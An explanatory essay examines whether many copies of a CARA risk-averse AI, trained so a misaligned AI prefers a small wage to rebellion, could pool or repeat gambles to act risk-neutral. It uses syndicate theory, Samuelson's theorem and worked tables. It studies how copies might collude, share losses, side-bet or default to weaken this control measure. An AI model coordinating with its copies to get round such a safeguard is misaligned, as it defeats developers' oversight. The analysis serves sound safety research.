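# Can a population of individually risk-averse AIs act risk-neutral by pooling risk?

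## Risk aversion in one agent and risk neutrality in a group

An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount of money to a gamble with the same average payoff. It is risk-neutral if it ranks gambles only by their average payoff. Both attitudes can exist in the same organisation. The shareholders of a large company may each be careful with their own savings while the company takes on ventures that would be too risky for any one of them alone, because each shareholder bears only a small part of the loss.

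In June 2026, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* that companies train AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, so that an AI with bad goals would prefer a small, reliable wage to a gamble on rebellion. But developers run many copies of one AI at once. If risk-averse copies can act together like one risk-neutral agent, the safeguard is weaker than it looks.

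Suppose someone offers an AI an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing $600. The average payoff is a gain of $200, with a standard deviation of $800, so a risk-neutral agent would accept. This AI is cautious and refuses. Would a thousand AIs like it also refuse if they could talk to each other and share their gains and losses? The question is ambiguous, because the group could be offered one gamble to divide or a thousand gambles, one each, which are very different offers.

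### How the shape of a utility function makes an agent cautious

The standard tool for describing such an agent is expected utility theory, the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it assigns every outcome a probability. It then picks the option whose utility is highest on average. (The same entry counts risk aversion among four major challenges to the theory, because some people's caution fits no utility function at all. The cautious AI of the example is simpler than those people: its caution sits entirely in the shape of the function.)

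The agent judges a gamble by its average utility, which can fall even as average money rises. This happens when the utility function is concave, meaning that it rises with wealth but less and less steeply, so losing a dollar lowers utility more than gaining a dollar raises it. For the AI in the example, starting with no money, a gain of $100 adds 0.63 units of utility and a loss of $100 subtracts 1.72. A coin flip between the two leaves its average money unchanged but lowers its average utility, so it refuses. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk*, a chapter of graduate lecture notes, states that an agent is risk-averse if and only if its utility function is concave, and risk-neutral if and only if the function is a straight line.

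This curve represents only the agent's preferences between gambles. Thornley and MacAskill point out that we can't infer from a flatter stretch how hard a rich agent will work for its next dollar.

Economists compare gambles in dollars using the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount an agent values as much as a given gamble. The utility of that amount equals the average utility of the gamble. The certainty equivalent is the average payoff for a risk-neutral agent and less than that for a risk-averse one. It can be negative, in which case an agent that already holds the gamble would pay to get rid of it.

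A second number, absolute risk aversion, describes the agent itself, whatever gamble it faces. It equals −u″(w)/u′(w), which is how sharply the utility function bends at wealth w relative to how steeply it climbs there. John Pratt set out the measure in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964). Its inverse, risk tolerance, has the advantage of being in dollars. In *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, Smith (2004) repeats a rule of thumb that an agent's risk tolerance is roughly the sum r at which it doesn't care whether it takes a coin flip that wins r or loses half of r.

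### Constant absolute risk aversion

The cautious AI has a risk tolerance of $100, so by the rule of thumb it is roughly indifferent to a coin flip between winning $100 and losing $50. The gamble it is offered pays worse than two to one and is about ten times as large, so we would expect the AI to refuse even without the calculation.

What makes this AI unusual is that its tolerance is $100 whether it owns nothing or a million dollars. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, and the utility function behind it is

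u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is wealth and the coefficient α sets the strength of the caution. Risk tolerance is 1/α, so $100 means α = 0.01 per dollar, the value Thornley and MacAskill use as their illustration. For a gamble X the certainty equivalent works out as

CE(X) = −(1/α) × ln(average of e^(−αX)).

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train language models towards this function in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They work through the example of a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. For an agent with α = 0.01, the average of e^(−0.01X) is 0.684, which gives a certainty equivalent of about $38. The agent would therefore choose the flip over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39, although the flip is worth $50 on average.

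For the gamble with $1,000 to gain and $600 to lose, e^(−0.01X) is e^(−10), about 0.00005, if the AI wins and e^6, about 403.4, if it loses. The average of the two is 201.7, its natural logarithm is 5.307, and multiplying by −100 gives **−$531**. An AI already holding this gamble would pay up to $531 to get out of it, even though the most it can lose is $600 and the average result is a gain.

The $1,000 prize barely affects that figure, which would still be −$531 if the prize were a billion dollars. CARA utility never rises above 1, however wealthy the agent is, so beyond a certain point a bigger prize adds almost nothing. An agent with α = 0.01 will refuse any coin flip that puts more than about $69 at risk, whatever the prize. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk Averse AIs*, Thornley says that such an AI, however rich it already is, always badly wants about $400 more and cares about practically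 nothing beyond that. From any starting point, an extra $400 closes 98% of the gap between the AI's current utility and 1.

When the stakes are small compared with the agent's risk tolerance, the certainty equivalent is close to the mean minus half of α times the variance. For a normally distributed gamble, this formula is exact at any size. It gives $37.50 for the $100 coin flip, which is nearly right. For the running gamble, the stakes are too large and the formula gives −$3,000, even though the AI can lose at most $600.

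Halving a gamble halves its mean but cuts its variance to a quarter. As a gamble shrinks, the penalty for risk therefore falls much faster than the average gain, which is important for groups. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a risk-averse agent is approximately risk-neutral towards small risks. The same AI can be very cautious about $600 and nearly indifferent to risk when only 60 cents are at stake.

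Most people don't have CARA preferences. A millionaire will usually take bets that a student would refuse. A common model of this is constant relative risk aversion, with the utility function u(w) = w^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or the logarithm of wealth when ρ = 1. Risk tolerance is then w/ρ, which is proportional to wealth. An agent with logarithmic utility refuses the running gamble if it has $1,000, is indifferent if it has $1,500, and accepts if it has $10,000.

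| Agent | Risk tolerance | Value of the running gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | unlimited | +$200 |
| CARA, α = 0.01, any wealth | $100 | −$531 |
| CARA, α = 0.000001, any wealth | $1,000,000 | +$199.68 |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth $1,000 | $1,000 | −$106 |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth $10,000 | $10,000 | +$169 |

The third row is there because "risk-averse" covers a very wide range. Thornley and MacAskill think that a coefficient 10,000 times smaller than 0.01 could still serve their purpose, at a higher wage, and an AI like that would take the running gamble on its own. A single CARA agent accepts the gamble only if its risk tolerance is above about $1,530.

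Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), an agent's caution doesn't depend on its wealth. Forethought concedes that this describes humans poorly, but it is much of CARA's appeal as a training target. Unlike an AI with logarithmic utility, a CARA agent would not take more risk as it saved its wages. Nor would it change its choices because another gain or loss, independent of the current gamble, was pending. Trainers can therefore tell which answer is right without knowing what the AI thinks it owns, or whether it counts the money of other copies as its own.

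### What "the group acts risk-neutral" can mean

People use this phrase for at least three different situations, and evidence about one of them can tell you very little about the others.

In a pool, members agree beforehand how to divide their joint gains and losses, then decide together whether to accept a gamble. The pool acts risk-neutral if every member votes for any gamble with a positive average payoff. Each member votes based on its own share, which in an efficient pool depends on its risk tolerance. Smith sets a similar requirement for a company that serves its shareholders: if some shareholders prefer their share of one venture to their share of another, and none prefers the reverse, the company should also prefer the first. Pooling doesn't change the members' attitudes to risk, so a member that votes for the joint gamble would still refuse to take on all of it alone.

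A much stronger claim is that each member starts to judge its own gambles by their average payoffs, even at full size. Philosophers have an argument that lends this some support. Suppose many copies of a cautious agent each face a separate gamble, and each copy would rather all of them gamble than none. Then perhaps they should all gamble, either by agreement or because each can expect the others to reason as it does. Thornley and MacAskill choose CARA partly to avoid this argument. If a CARA agent dislikes each gamble in a set of independent gambles, it also dislikes the whole set, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The argument does apply to many other kinds of risk aversion. But their reply covers only separate gambles taken at full size, and doesn't settle what copies would do with one gamble they could split.

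A firm that runs a thousand AIs collects all their results, so it may order each of them to choose the option with the best average result when the firm's money is at stake. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* defends a policy of this sort on the grounds that someone responsible for many similar choices should consider them together, and that risk-neutral choices almost certainly do better in aggregate. Companies have had the opposite problem with human staff for decades. Smith notes that managers in the same firm often differ widely in their tolerance for risk, so one turns down an investment that the others would happily make.

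These situations differ greatly in how much they matter for the safety proposal. An AI that is risk-neutral with its employer's money because its employer told it to be is doing its job, and it can still be fully cautious with its own resources. The worry is about AIs that become willing to gamble on their own behalf, whether through a pool or individually.

### Instances, weights and what decides the answer

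"A thousand AIs exactly like it" is realistic, because language models run as many identical copies. Each running copy, called an instance, uses the same weights, which are the parameters the model learned in training. The instances therefore share whatever attitude to risk the training produced, but they don't necessarily share resources or want to. "AI" can mean either an instance or the weights, and for most purposes either use is fine. The choice matters a lot for a question about groups, because a thousand instances look like a thousand agents if "AI" means an instance, but like a single agent if it means the weights.

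Whether the thousand agents accept depends first on whether they split a gamble or repeat it. If they split one gamble equally, each stands to gain $1 or lose $0.60, stakes so small that a risk tolerance of $100 hardly matters. If they repeat it, they take a thousand separate gambles, each with a possible gain of $1,000 and a possible loss of $600. The group's average gain and its largest possible loss are then both a thousand times larger than with a single gamble. People often appeal to "the law of averages" in both cases, but the repeated gambles need closer examination.

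How well pooling works also depends on whether the risks are independent, meaning that one instance's result doesn't help predict another's. If a thousand gambles each depend on a separate coin flip, close to half will win, and the winners can compensate the losers. If a single flip decides all thousand, the members all win or all lose, so there is never a winner to compensate a loser. Independence is harder to get with copies of one model, because they learned the same things from the same data and are likely to make the same mistakes.

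The effect of pooling also depends on whose resources each instance values. Forethought describes two extremes. With zero caring, an instance is indifferent to whether another instance gets $5 or nothing. With equal caring, it is indifferent between getting $5 itself and having another instance get it. Instances that care equally would pool their risks without being made to, but splitting a loss among them does not make the risk more acceptable to any of them. Each one considers the total across all copies, which still includes the whole $600 loss.

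## Splitting one gamble among many agents

Suppose a cautious AI refuses an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing $600. Sixteen copies of it, each caring only about its own money, would accept the gamble if they could split it equally and trust each other to pay, because each copy would then stand to gain $62.50 or lose $37.50.

According to Pazdera, Schumacher and Werker (2014), in *Cooperative Investment in Incomplete Markets Under Financial Fairness*, Bruno de Finetti formulated the problem of dividing risk among many agents in the 1940s for insurers that wanted to pool their claims, and Karl Borch gave it its first modern treatment in 1962. Borch's insurers had to bear whatever claims arrived, but in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), the economist Robert Wilson also let the group choose its risks. Wilson defines a syndicate as a group that must make a common decision under uncertainty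 and will divide the resulting money among its members.

### Borch's condition for efficient sharing

A division of a gamble is efficient if the members can't change it to benefit one of them without hurting another. Borch found the condition that an efficient division must meet: the ratio between any two members' marginal utilities is the same in every outcome. (Marginal utility is the utility that one more dollar would add.)

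Suppose one copy of the cautious AI holds the whole running gamble and a second copy holds nothing. If the gamble wins, the holder is so much richer that an extra dollar matters to it only 0.00005 times as much as to the second AI. If the gamble loses, an extra dollar matters to the holder 403 times as much. Both can gain from a trade in which the second AI covers some of the loss in return for some of the winnings. Further trades can benefit both until this ratio is the same after a win as after a loss. For identical CARA agents, that happens when each takes half the gamble, with $500 to gain and $300 to lose. One may also pay the other a fixed amount regardless of the outcome.

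In general, the group gives each member i a weight λᵢ and divides the money so that λᵢuᵢ′(wᵢ) is the same for every member. Raising a member's weight gives that member more money. Each choice of weights gives a different efficient division, and Borch's condition doesn't determine which one the members should choose.

Such a pool is easy to run for two reasons. In *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, Hara and Kuzmics (2004) explain that each member's wealth depends only on the group's total and rises whenever the total rises, so nobody profits from a joint loss. Pazdera and colleagues add that the best rule for dividing the total doesn't depend on how likely each total is. Members who agree on the probabilities can therefore settle the rule before they know which gambles will come up.

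### Why risk tolerances add up

Wilson's result follows from Borch's condition in a few lines. Let fᵢ(x) be member i's part of a total x, and let v be the utility function that describes the group's choices. Efficient sharing means that

λᵢuᵢ′(fᵢ(x)) = v′(x) for every member i.

Taking logarithms and differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

fᵢ′(x) / tᵢ = 1 / t,

where tᵢ is the member's risk tolerance and t is the group's. Member i's part of the next dollar is therefore tᵢ/t, its fraction of the group's tolerance. These fractions must sum to one, so t is the sum of the members' tolerances. Wilson (1967) had already found, in a special case about a syndicate's dividends, that the group acts like one individual whose attitude to risk combines those of the members.

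If an AI with a tolerance of $300 joins one with a tolerance of $100, the first takes three quarters of every gamble and the pair has a tolerance of $400. If one AI with a tolerance of $1 million joins a thousand AIs that each have a tolerance of $100, the newcomer should carry 91% of every gamble, and the cautious majority hardly affects which gambles the pool accepts. A single fully risk-neutral member with enough money would carry all the risk, and the pool would be risk-neutral too.

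For n identical CARA agents, the result is even easier to see. Each takes X/n of a gamble X, so its utility is

1 − e^(−αX/n).

This is also the utility that a single agent with coefficient α/n would get from the whole of X. Every member therefore votes exactly as that single agent would choose. The pool's certainty equivalent is

CE(X) = −(n/α) × ln(average of e^(−αX/n)).

With α = 0.01, the running gamble comes out as follows.

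| Members | Joint risk tolerance | Each member gains or loses | Value to the pool | Value to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $1,000 or $600 | −$531 | −$531 |
| 2 | $200 | $500 or $300 | −$461 | −$231 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $100 or $60 | −$91 | −$9.08 |
| 15 | $1,500 | $66.67 or $40 | −$4 | −$0.26 |
| 16 | $1,600 | $62.50 or $37.50 | +$8 | +$0.49 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $10 or $6 | +$168 | +$1.68 |
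| 1,000 | $100,000 | $1 or $0.60 | +$197 | +$0.20 |
| 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $0.10 or $0.06 | +$199.68 | +$0.02 |

A single CARA agent needs a risk tolerance of about $1,530 to accept this gamble, so a group whose members each have a risk tolerance of $100 needs 16 members. A group of eight would refuse it however large the prize, because each member would have to risk $75, and none would risk more than $69 on a coin flip.

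The penalty for risk is roughly inversely proportional to the number of members, n. For large pools it is close to $3,200/n, or $32 for 100 members and $3.20 for 1,000. It never reaches zero, because a group of risk-averse members is also risk-averse, but for 1,000 AIs it is at most 2% of the average payoff.

The last column of the table, however, shows that if members share equally and newcomers join for free, the value to each member peaks at about $3.16, when the pool has 31 members. Members who care only about themselves would stop admitting others at that point, when the gamble is worth only about $98 to the whole pool. To get closer to $200, they would have to charge newcomers for their shares.

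Equal shares matter too. Smith notes that when shares are already fixed, each shareholder wants the company's risk tolerance to equal their own tolerance divided by their fraction of the shares. An AI with a tolerance of $100 and a tenth of the running gamble therefore wants the pool to have a tolerance of $1,000, which is too low to accept the gamble, so it votes no. Any member with more than about 6.5% of the gamble would do the same unless the others paid it to agree.

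### How large a gamble a million AIs would take

A million of these AIs have a joint risk tolerance of $100 million. They are nearly risk-neutral about stakes well below that amount but remain as cautious as before about stakes well above it.

For identical CARA agents, each member's choice depends on the size of the gamble per member. If the group and the gamble both grow a thousandfold, each member faces the same choice as before. The table above can therefore be rescaled to a million members by enlarging the gamble in proportion to the group.

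| Gain or loss for the whole pool | Average payoff | Value to a million AIs |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million or $600,000 | +$200,000 | +$197,000 |
| $10 million or $6 million | +$2 million | +$1.68 million |
| $100 million or $60 million | +$20 million | −$9.1 million |
| $1 billion or $600 million | +$200 million | −$531 million |

The million AIs stop accepting the gamble when the possible gain reaches about $65 million and the possible loss about $39 million. They also refuse any coin flip that puts more than about $69 million at risk, whatever the prize. In the last row, each member again faces the full running gamble, so splitting does not help.

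The claim that the group is risk-neutral is therefore incomplete without a range of stakes. That range grows in proportion to the number of copies, so a developer that runs ten times as many copies gives them ten times the joint risk tolerance.

Human groups don't seem to use all the risk tolerance they have. Smith reports that top executives interviewed by one consultant typically gave their firm a risk tolerance of about one-sixth of the book value of its equity. By Smith's calculations, a large company that followed its shareholders' preferences should have a much higher tolerance than decision analysts usually suggest. Wilson's sum is the tolerance a pool could have if its members shared risk efficiently, and real organisations may fall well short of it.

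### When a group behaves like one agent

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989) begin *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* by asking whether three oil companies that could buy a drilling lease together must agree on how to divide the costs and revenues before deciding whether to buy. They assume that departing from the status quo requires unanimous consent and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Under these assumptions, the companies can decide first and divide later if their utility functions have the same shape, in a precise sense.

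The relevant family is called HARA, for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion. An agent belongs to it if its risk tolerance is a straight-line function of its wealth:

t(w) = a + bw.

Two HARA agents have the same shape if they have the same slope b, even if one has a much larger a and is therefore much more tolerant of risk. CARA is the case b = 0, where risk tolerance is the same at any wealth. Logarithmic utility has b = 1, and constant relative risk aversion with coefficient ρ has b = 1/ρ.

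Pratt and Zeckhauser show that when all members share one b, they divide every gamble in the same constant proportions, after any fixed side payments. They lose nothing by sharing several gambles separately. Whether one gamble is better than another doesn't depend on how the members will divide it, and the group acts like one agent whose risk tolerance is b times its total wealth plus the sum of the a's.

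The last formula implies that CARA and logarithmic agents pool risk differently. For logarithmic agents, joint tolerance equals total wealth, so extra members raise it only if they add wealth. A thousand of them with $1 each value the running gamble at −$106, the same as one logarithmic agent with $1,000. A thousand CARA agents with $1 each value it at +$197, because each adds $100 of tolerance regardless of its wealth. Since copies cost little to make, a group of CARA agents can grow more willing to gamble by adding them, even though a single CARA agent doesn't become more willing as it gets richer.

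Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that when a group's members don't share a HARA shape, the group will, at almost any starting point, accept a lottery between some options even though it would reject each option on its own. They call this a "Horror", short for "Happily Okays Randomized Risks Over Rejects". They compare it to a couple choosing a holiday. One wants tennis in the Bahamas, the other wants shopping in Paris, and each would rather stay at home than go on the other's trip. They wouldn't agree on either trip, but both may agree to toss a coin between them.

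The same thing can happen with nothing but money at stake. Take an AI with logarithmic utility and $300, and pair it with a CARA AI with α = 0.01. Someone offers them an even chance of gaining $760 or losing $260. They refuse, because no division satisfies both. They also refuse, naturally, to throw away $1. But they will accept a coin toss that decides which of these two bad options they get, if they agree on the following terms:

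| What happens | Logarithmic AI | CARA AI |
|---|---|---|
| They throw away $1 | −$21 | +$20 |
| They take the gamble and lose | −$185 | −$75 |
| They take the gamble and win | +$615 | +$145 |

The package is worth about 84 cents to the logarithmic AI and 27 cents to the CARA AI. Both gain because the logarithmic AI needs money more, relative to its partner, when it has to gamble. It pays its partner if the toss means they don't gamble, and gets a better deal if they do. A single agent that maximises expected utility would never prefer a mixture of two options to doing nothing if it ranked doing nothing above each of them.

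Suen (2018), in *Standard Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk Sharing*, gives another case. Two members, one with CARA utility and the other with constant relative risk aversion, jointly choose how much to put into a risky asset. They then face an unrelated risk to their wealth that they can't insure against. Alone, the CARA member wouldn't change its investment and the other would cut back, but together they raise their investment from 5.093 to 5.105.

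Both oddities are real but small. Suen's pair changes its investment by about a quarter of one percent, and the coin toss gains little more than a dollar on a gamble with a $760 prize. Pratt and Zeckhauser acknowledge that such behaviour may rarely arise in practice. A mixed pool of AIs would be harder to model exactly, but these examples give no reason to expect it to be wildly erratic.

How a mixed pool divides risk as it grows richer could matter more. Hara and Kuzmics show that, as the group's total wealth rises, the members whose risk tolerance rises fastest with wealth take nearly all of each further dollar of gain or loss. If a pool contains one logarithmic AI and ten CARA AIs, the logarithmic AI carries ten elevenths of any small additional gamble once it has $10,000 of its own, and the pool's attitude to risk is then mostly determined by that one member.

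### Whether copies of one model have the same shape

Copies of one model seem to be ideal members because they run on the same weights. If their utility functions are identical, those functions don't need to belong to the HARA family, provided the copies start with equal wealth and share equally. Equal division then satisfies Borch's condition in every outcome, and the group acts like one agent facing a gamble n times smaller. Pratt and Zeckhauser's theorem allows isolated exceptions of this kind. But if some copies have saved more than others, or bargain for a larger share, the HARA condition matters again. Exact CARA avoids this problem because differences in wealth don't change any copy's choices.

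No trained model will have an exactly CARA utility function. Forethought expects AIs to approximate one at best, and acknowledges that a misaligned AI's preferences may be messy and depend on context. A copy working on a company's accounts and another writing a heist novel could respond differently to the same gamble.

If context changes only how risk-averse each copy is, every copy is still CARA and the pool still behaves like one consistent agent. But the pool will take more risk than the average coefficient suggests, because its risk tolerance is the sum of the copies' tolerances. Suppose two copies have α = 0.01 and two have α = 0.001. Their average coefficient is 0.0055, and four identical AIs with that coefficient would have a joint tolerance of $727 and refuse the running example's gamble. The mixed group has a joint tolerance of $2,200 and accepts it. Uneven training therefore makes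 a pool less cautious, even if the average coefficient is right.

If context changes the shape of the utility curve, the pool can show the same anomalies as a mixed group. The size of the stakes might have a similar effect. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* that developers can feasibly train risk aversion only on low-stakes gambles, so a model could follow the CARA curve for small sums and some other curve for large ones. Forethought describes their results as encouraging but imperfect, with risk aversion learned at low stakes carrying over substantially to astronomically high ones.

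Pooling keeps each member's stake small. When a million copies equally share a gamble with $10 million to gain and $6 million to lose, each stands to gain $10 or lose $6, and training can cover stakes of that size. A developer might therefore predict the pool's decision better than that of a single copy facing the whole gamble.

### When copies disagree about probabilities

Copies with identical weights can still hold different beliefs. One may have read a document that another hasn't, and so give the gamble better odds. Eliashberg and Winkler (1981), in *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making*, suggest that members with different information pool it and base their probabilities on all of it, or adopt the estimates of an outside expert. Copies of one model are unusually well placed to pool information, because they can exchange notes and, if they process the same text in the same way, should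 reach similar estimates.

CARA agents can act as a single agent even if they still disagree. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's formula, the group's beliefs are a geometric average of the members' probabilities, weighted by risk tolerance. Suppose one copy thinks the chance of winning is 90% (odds of nine to one) and an equally cautious copy thinks it is 50% (one to one). The geometric average of the odds is three to one, so the pair acts as if the chance were 75%.

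They will also bet against each other. With no other gamble on offer, both would gladly agree that the optimist receives $27.50 from the other after a win and pays $82.50 after a loss, because each comes out ahead by its own estimate. The ideal size of this side bet depends only on how much they disagree, not on the gamble they share. Disagreement therefore gives cautious copies a reason to take risks they would otherwise avoid, which works against the purpose of pooling.

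For agents with other utility functions, the group's beliefs can depend on how its members divide the payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, consider two logarithmic agents with different beliefs. Under one efficient division, the pair acts like a single logarithmic agent whose beliefs are the simple average of theirs. Other divisions weight their beliefs unequally, so the pair's estimate of the odds depends on the division they agree on. If one of the two has a square-root utility function instead, no single utility function and set of beliefs describes the pair. Pratt and Zeckhauser conclude that, when members disagree, only groups made up entirely of CARA agents reliably avoid the anomaly.

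Wilson thought that a group whose members disagree acts like one agent only if it shares each outcome's payoff linearly, with each member taking a constant fraction plus or minus a fixed sum. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) showed that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary. An earlier draft of the paper describes a three-member group that acts like one agent although two of its members couldn't do so on their own. Those two could not recruit the third by stating a joint attitude to risk and a joint set of beliefs, because the third would need to know each member's attitude and beliefs separately. A pool of CARA copies can add members one at a time without this difficulty.

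Trading also changes the beliefs an observer would infer from the members' bets. *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (Pennock and Wellman, 2000) describes agents that can bet on every relevant event. The price an agent will pay for a ticket worth $1 if an event happens depends on how likely it thinks the event is and how much it would need the dollar then. This price is the agent's "risk-neutral probability" for the event. Agents trade until their risk-neutral probabilities agree, and from then on each treats further small bets as a risk-neutral agent who believed those probabilities would.

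This agreement doesn't prove that trade makes a group risk-neutral, because the agreed number can be far from the actual probability. An AI that holds the whole gamble in the running example acts as if its chance of winning were about one in nine million. When a pool shares the gamble, every member acts as if the chance were 27% in a pool of 16, 46% in a pool of 100, and 49.6% in a pool of 1,000. Members agree perfectly within each pool, but only the largest pool's number is close to the true 50%.

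### Members with little money

So far we have assumed that each member can pay its share of a loss. CARA utility is defined at any wealth, even below zero, but an AI with an empty account can't pay $37.50.

Forethought calculates that about 10 cents a day could be enough to secure an AI's cooperation, though it recommends paying more. At that wage, an AI in the smallest pool that accepts the running gamble would need 375 days to save its share of the $600. In a pool of 100, each member would need $6, which takes 60 days to save. Saving a share would take six days in a pool of 1,000 and one day in a pool of 6,000.

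Pazdera and colleagues study funds whose members can't fall below zero wealth. In their model, the group may choose only investments that leave its total wealth positive in every outcome. For AIs on a small wage, this rule can restrict gambles much more than their caution does. A million AIs have a joint risk tolerance of $100 million, but after one day's work they have only $100,000 between them. They can take a version of the running gamble that loses at most $100,000, and they value it within 0.3% of its average payoff. Their shortage of money limits the size of their gambles but doesn't make them more cautious about the ones they can afford.

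Members that can't pay don't add to the pool's capacity. If only 10 AIs in a pool of 100 have savings, those 10 must cover the whole $600, at $60 each. Even if they also keep all the winnings, they value the gamble at −$91 and refuse. They could accept if the other 90 pledged future wages, which count towards an AI's wealth as Forethought defines it. Ten cents a day is worth about $394 today at Forethought's 10% discount rate, so the pledge would be large enough, but someone would have to make sure the AIs honoured it.

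An AI that can fail to pay its losses will behave differently. Suppose it has no money and nobody can collect its debts. The running gamble then offers it $1,000 or nothing, which it values at about $69. Any of these AIs with less than about $69 to lose would accept the full gamble alone. Whoever offered the gamble bears the unpaid part of the $600, and so has good reason to ask for the money in advance.

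## Taking many gambles without sharing them

A cautious AI with no partners can't split the running gamble, but someone might offer it the same gamble a thousand times, with a separate coin flip each time. The average total gain would be $200,000, and the chance of losing money overall would be less than one in a quadrillion. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would value this offer at about −$531,000 and refuse it, though most people would expect even a very cautious agent to accept.

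### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them declined because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets win $5,000 on average, and Stefánsson calculates in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that the chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 2,300.

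Samuelson thought his colleague had misapplied the law of large numbers. As the number of bets grows, the average result per bet settles close to $50, but the total varies more widely and the worst case grows to a loss of $10,000. An agent that maximises expected utility has to weigh how much that unlikely loss would hurt, whereas the colleague looked only at his chance of coming out ahead. Samuelson shows that someone who always picks the option more likely to leave them better off would take a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million. They can also end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

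Samuelson then proves a theorem about agents that maximise expected utility. If such an agent would refuse a gamble at every wealth level it could reach during a finite series of independent gambles of that kind, it must also refuse the whole series.

The proof starts from the last gamble. After the first n − 1 gambles, the agent has some wealth W, and by assumption the average of u(W + X) is lower than u(W), whatever W is. Taking n gambles therefore gives a lower average utility than taking n − 1. By the same reasoning, n − 1 gambles are worse than n − 2, and so on down to none. The option to quit early doesn't help, because every gamble the agent takes lowers its average utility.

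(Samuelson's own sketch treats the first bet as unwise and builds up from there. Stefánsson reports an objection from the philosopher Lara Buchak: whether the first bet is unwise depends on which bets come after it. Working backwards avoids the problem.)

Many people find the conclusion hard to accept. Daniel Kahneman, whom Stefánsson quotes, thought that no sane person would turn down the hundred bets. But the theorem rests on a strong assumption, that the colleague would refuse the single bet at every wealth level from $9,900 below his present one to $19,800 above it. If he would take the single bet after a few wins, the theorem doesn't require him to refuse the series.

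### Why a CARA agent refuses all thousand

A CARA agent always meets the premise, because its choices don't depend on its wealth. We can also work out exactly how much it dislikes the series. When gambles are independent, the average of e^(−α(X₁ + … + Xₙ)) is the product of the separate averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

CE(X₁ + … + Xₙ) = CE(X₁) + … + CE(Xₙ).

An AI that values one copy of the example gamble at −$531 therefore values two at −$1,061 and a thousand at −$530,685. Whether the gamble's value is positive or negative, repetition multiplies it without changing its sign.

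The AI refuses almost entirely because of a loss that is practically impossible. The chance of losing all thousand flips is about e^(−693), but the utility of losing $600,000 is about −e^6000. Multiplying them gives −e^5307, which far outweighs the contribution of every likely outcome and is roughly the utility of a sure loss of $530,700. This makes CARA look unreasonable as a guide for people, but it also makes it very hard to tempt a CARA agent into a gamble by repeating it.

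### Agents that refuse one gamble and accept many

Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying the theorem too broadly, since an agent who rejects a single gamble may still accept a long series if the single gamble becomes acceptable at higher incomes and losses don't become infinitely bad at lower ones. Ross (1999) went further in *Adding Risks* and argued that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual".

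An AI with no money might value every dollar equally, except that each dollar of debt counts double. The running gamble gives it an even chance of gaining 1,000 units of utility or losing 1,200, so it refuses. Two such gambles give it a one-in-four chance of gaining $2,000, an even chance of gaining $400 and a one-in-four chance of losing $1,200, which counts as 2,400. Its average utility is 500 + 200 − 600 = +100, so it accepts. Samuelson's theorem doesn't apply because the AI would accept a single gamble if it started with $600.

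Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* (2023), gives Ross's general condition. An agent will accept any long enough series of favourable, independent gambles, provided that the series is reasonably well-behaved and that

U(x)e^(ax) → 0 as x → −∞, for every a > 0.

Utility must fall more slowly than any exponential as losses grow. The probability of a heavy total loss shrinks exponentially as the series gets longer, so the disutility of that loss must grow more slowly than that. CARA utility does not meet this condition because it is exponential.

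It might seem enough for an agent to become less cautious as it gets richer. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2023), states a theorem to this effect: if absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth, the agent will eventually side with expected value. This is too strong. Take the utility function

u(w) = −e^(−0.01w) − e^(−0.02w).

An agent whose utility is the sum of the utilities of two CARA agents, with α = 0.01 and α = 0.02, has absolute risk aversion that falls from 0.02 towards 0.01 as wealth rises. Both CARA agents refuse any number of running gambles, so this agent refuses too. Risk aversion that falls with wealth makes an agent less willing to accept many gambles. If an agent that can go into unlimited debt gets more cautious the poorer it is, its utility must fall at least exponentially as its debt grows, and Ross's condition fails. The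 AI that counts debt double satisfies the condition because it stops becoming more cautious once it is deep in debt.

According to Cozzolino's *Introduction to Reprints of 'Risk and Uncertainty'*, Samuelson's paper caught the attention of Pratt, Zeckhauser and other mathematical economists. In 1987, Pratt and Zeckhauser proposed a standard that applies even when an agent's choices vary with wealth. They call risk aversion "proper" if an agent that would refuse each of two independent gambles on its own always refuses the two together. Adding one gamble at a time extends this to any number of independent gambles.

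*Standard Risk Aversion* (1993) shows that risk aversion is proper if both −u″/u′ and −u‴/u″ fall as wealth rises. The second ratio, called absolute prudence, measures how strongly uncertainty makes an agent save. For logarithmic utility the ratios are 1/w and 2/w, which both fall as wealth w rises, so its risk aversion is proper. An AI with logarithmic utility and $1,400 values one copy of the running example gamble at −$14 and two copies together at −$182. It needs $1,500 before it will take one, and about $1,728 before it will take two.

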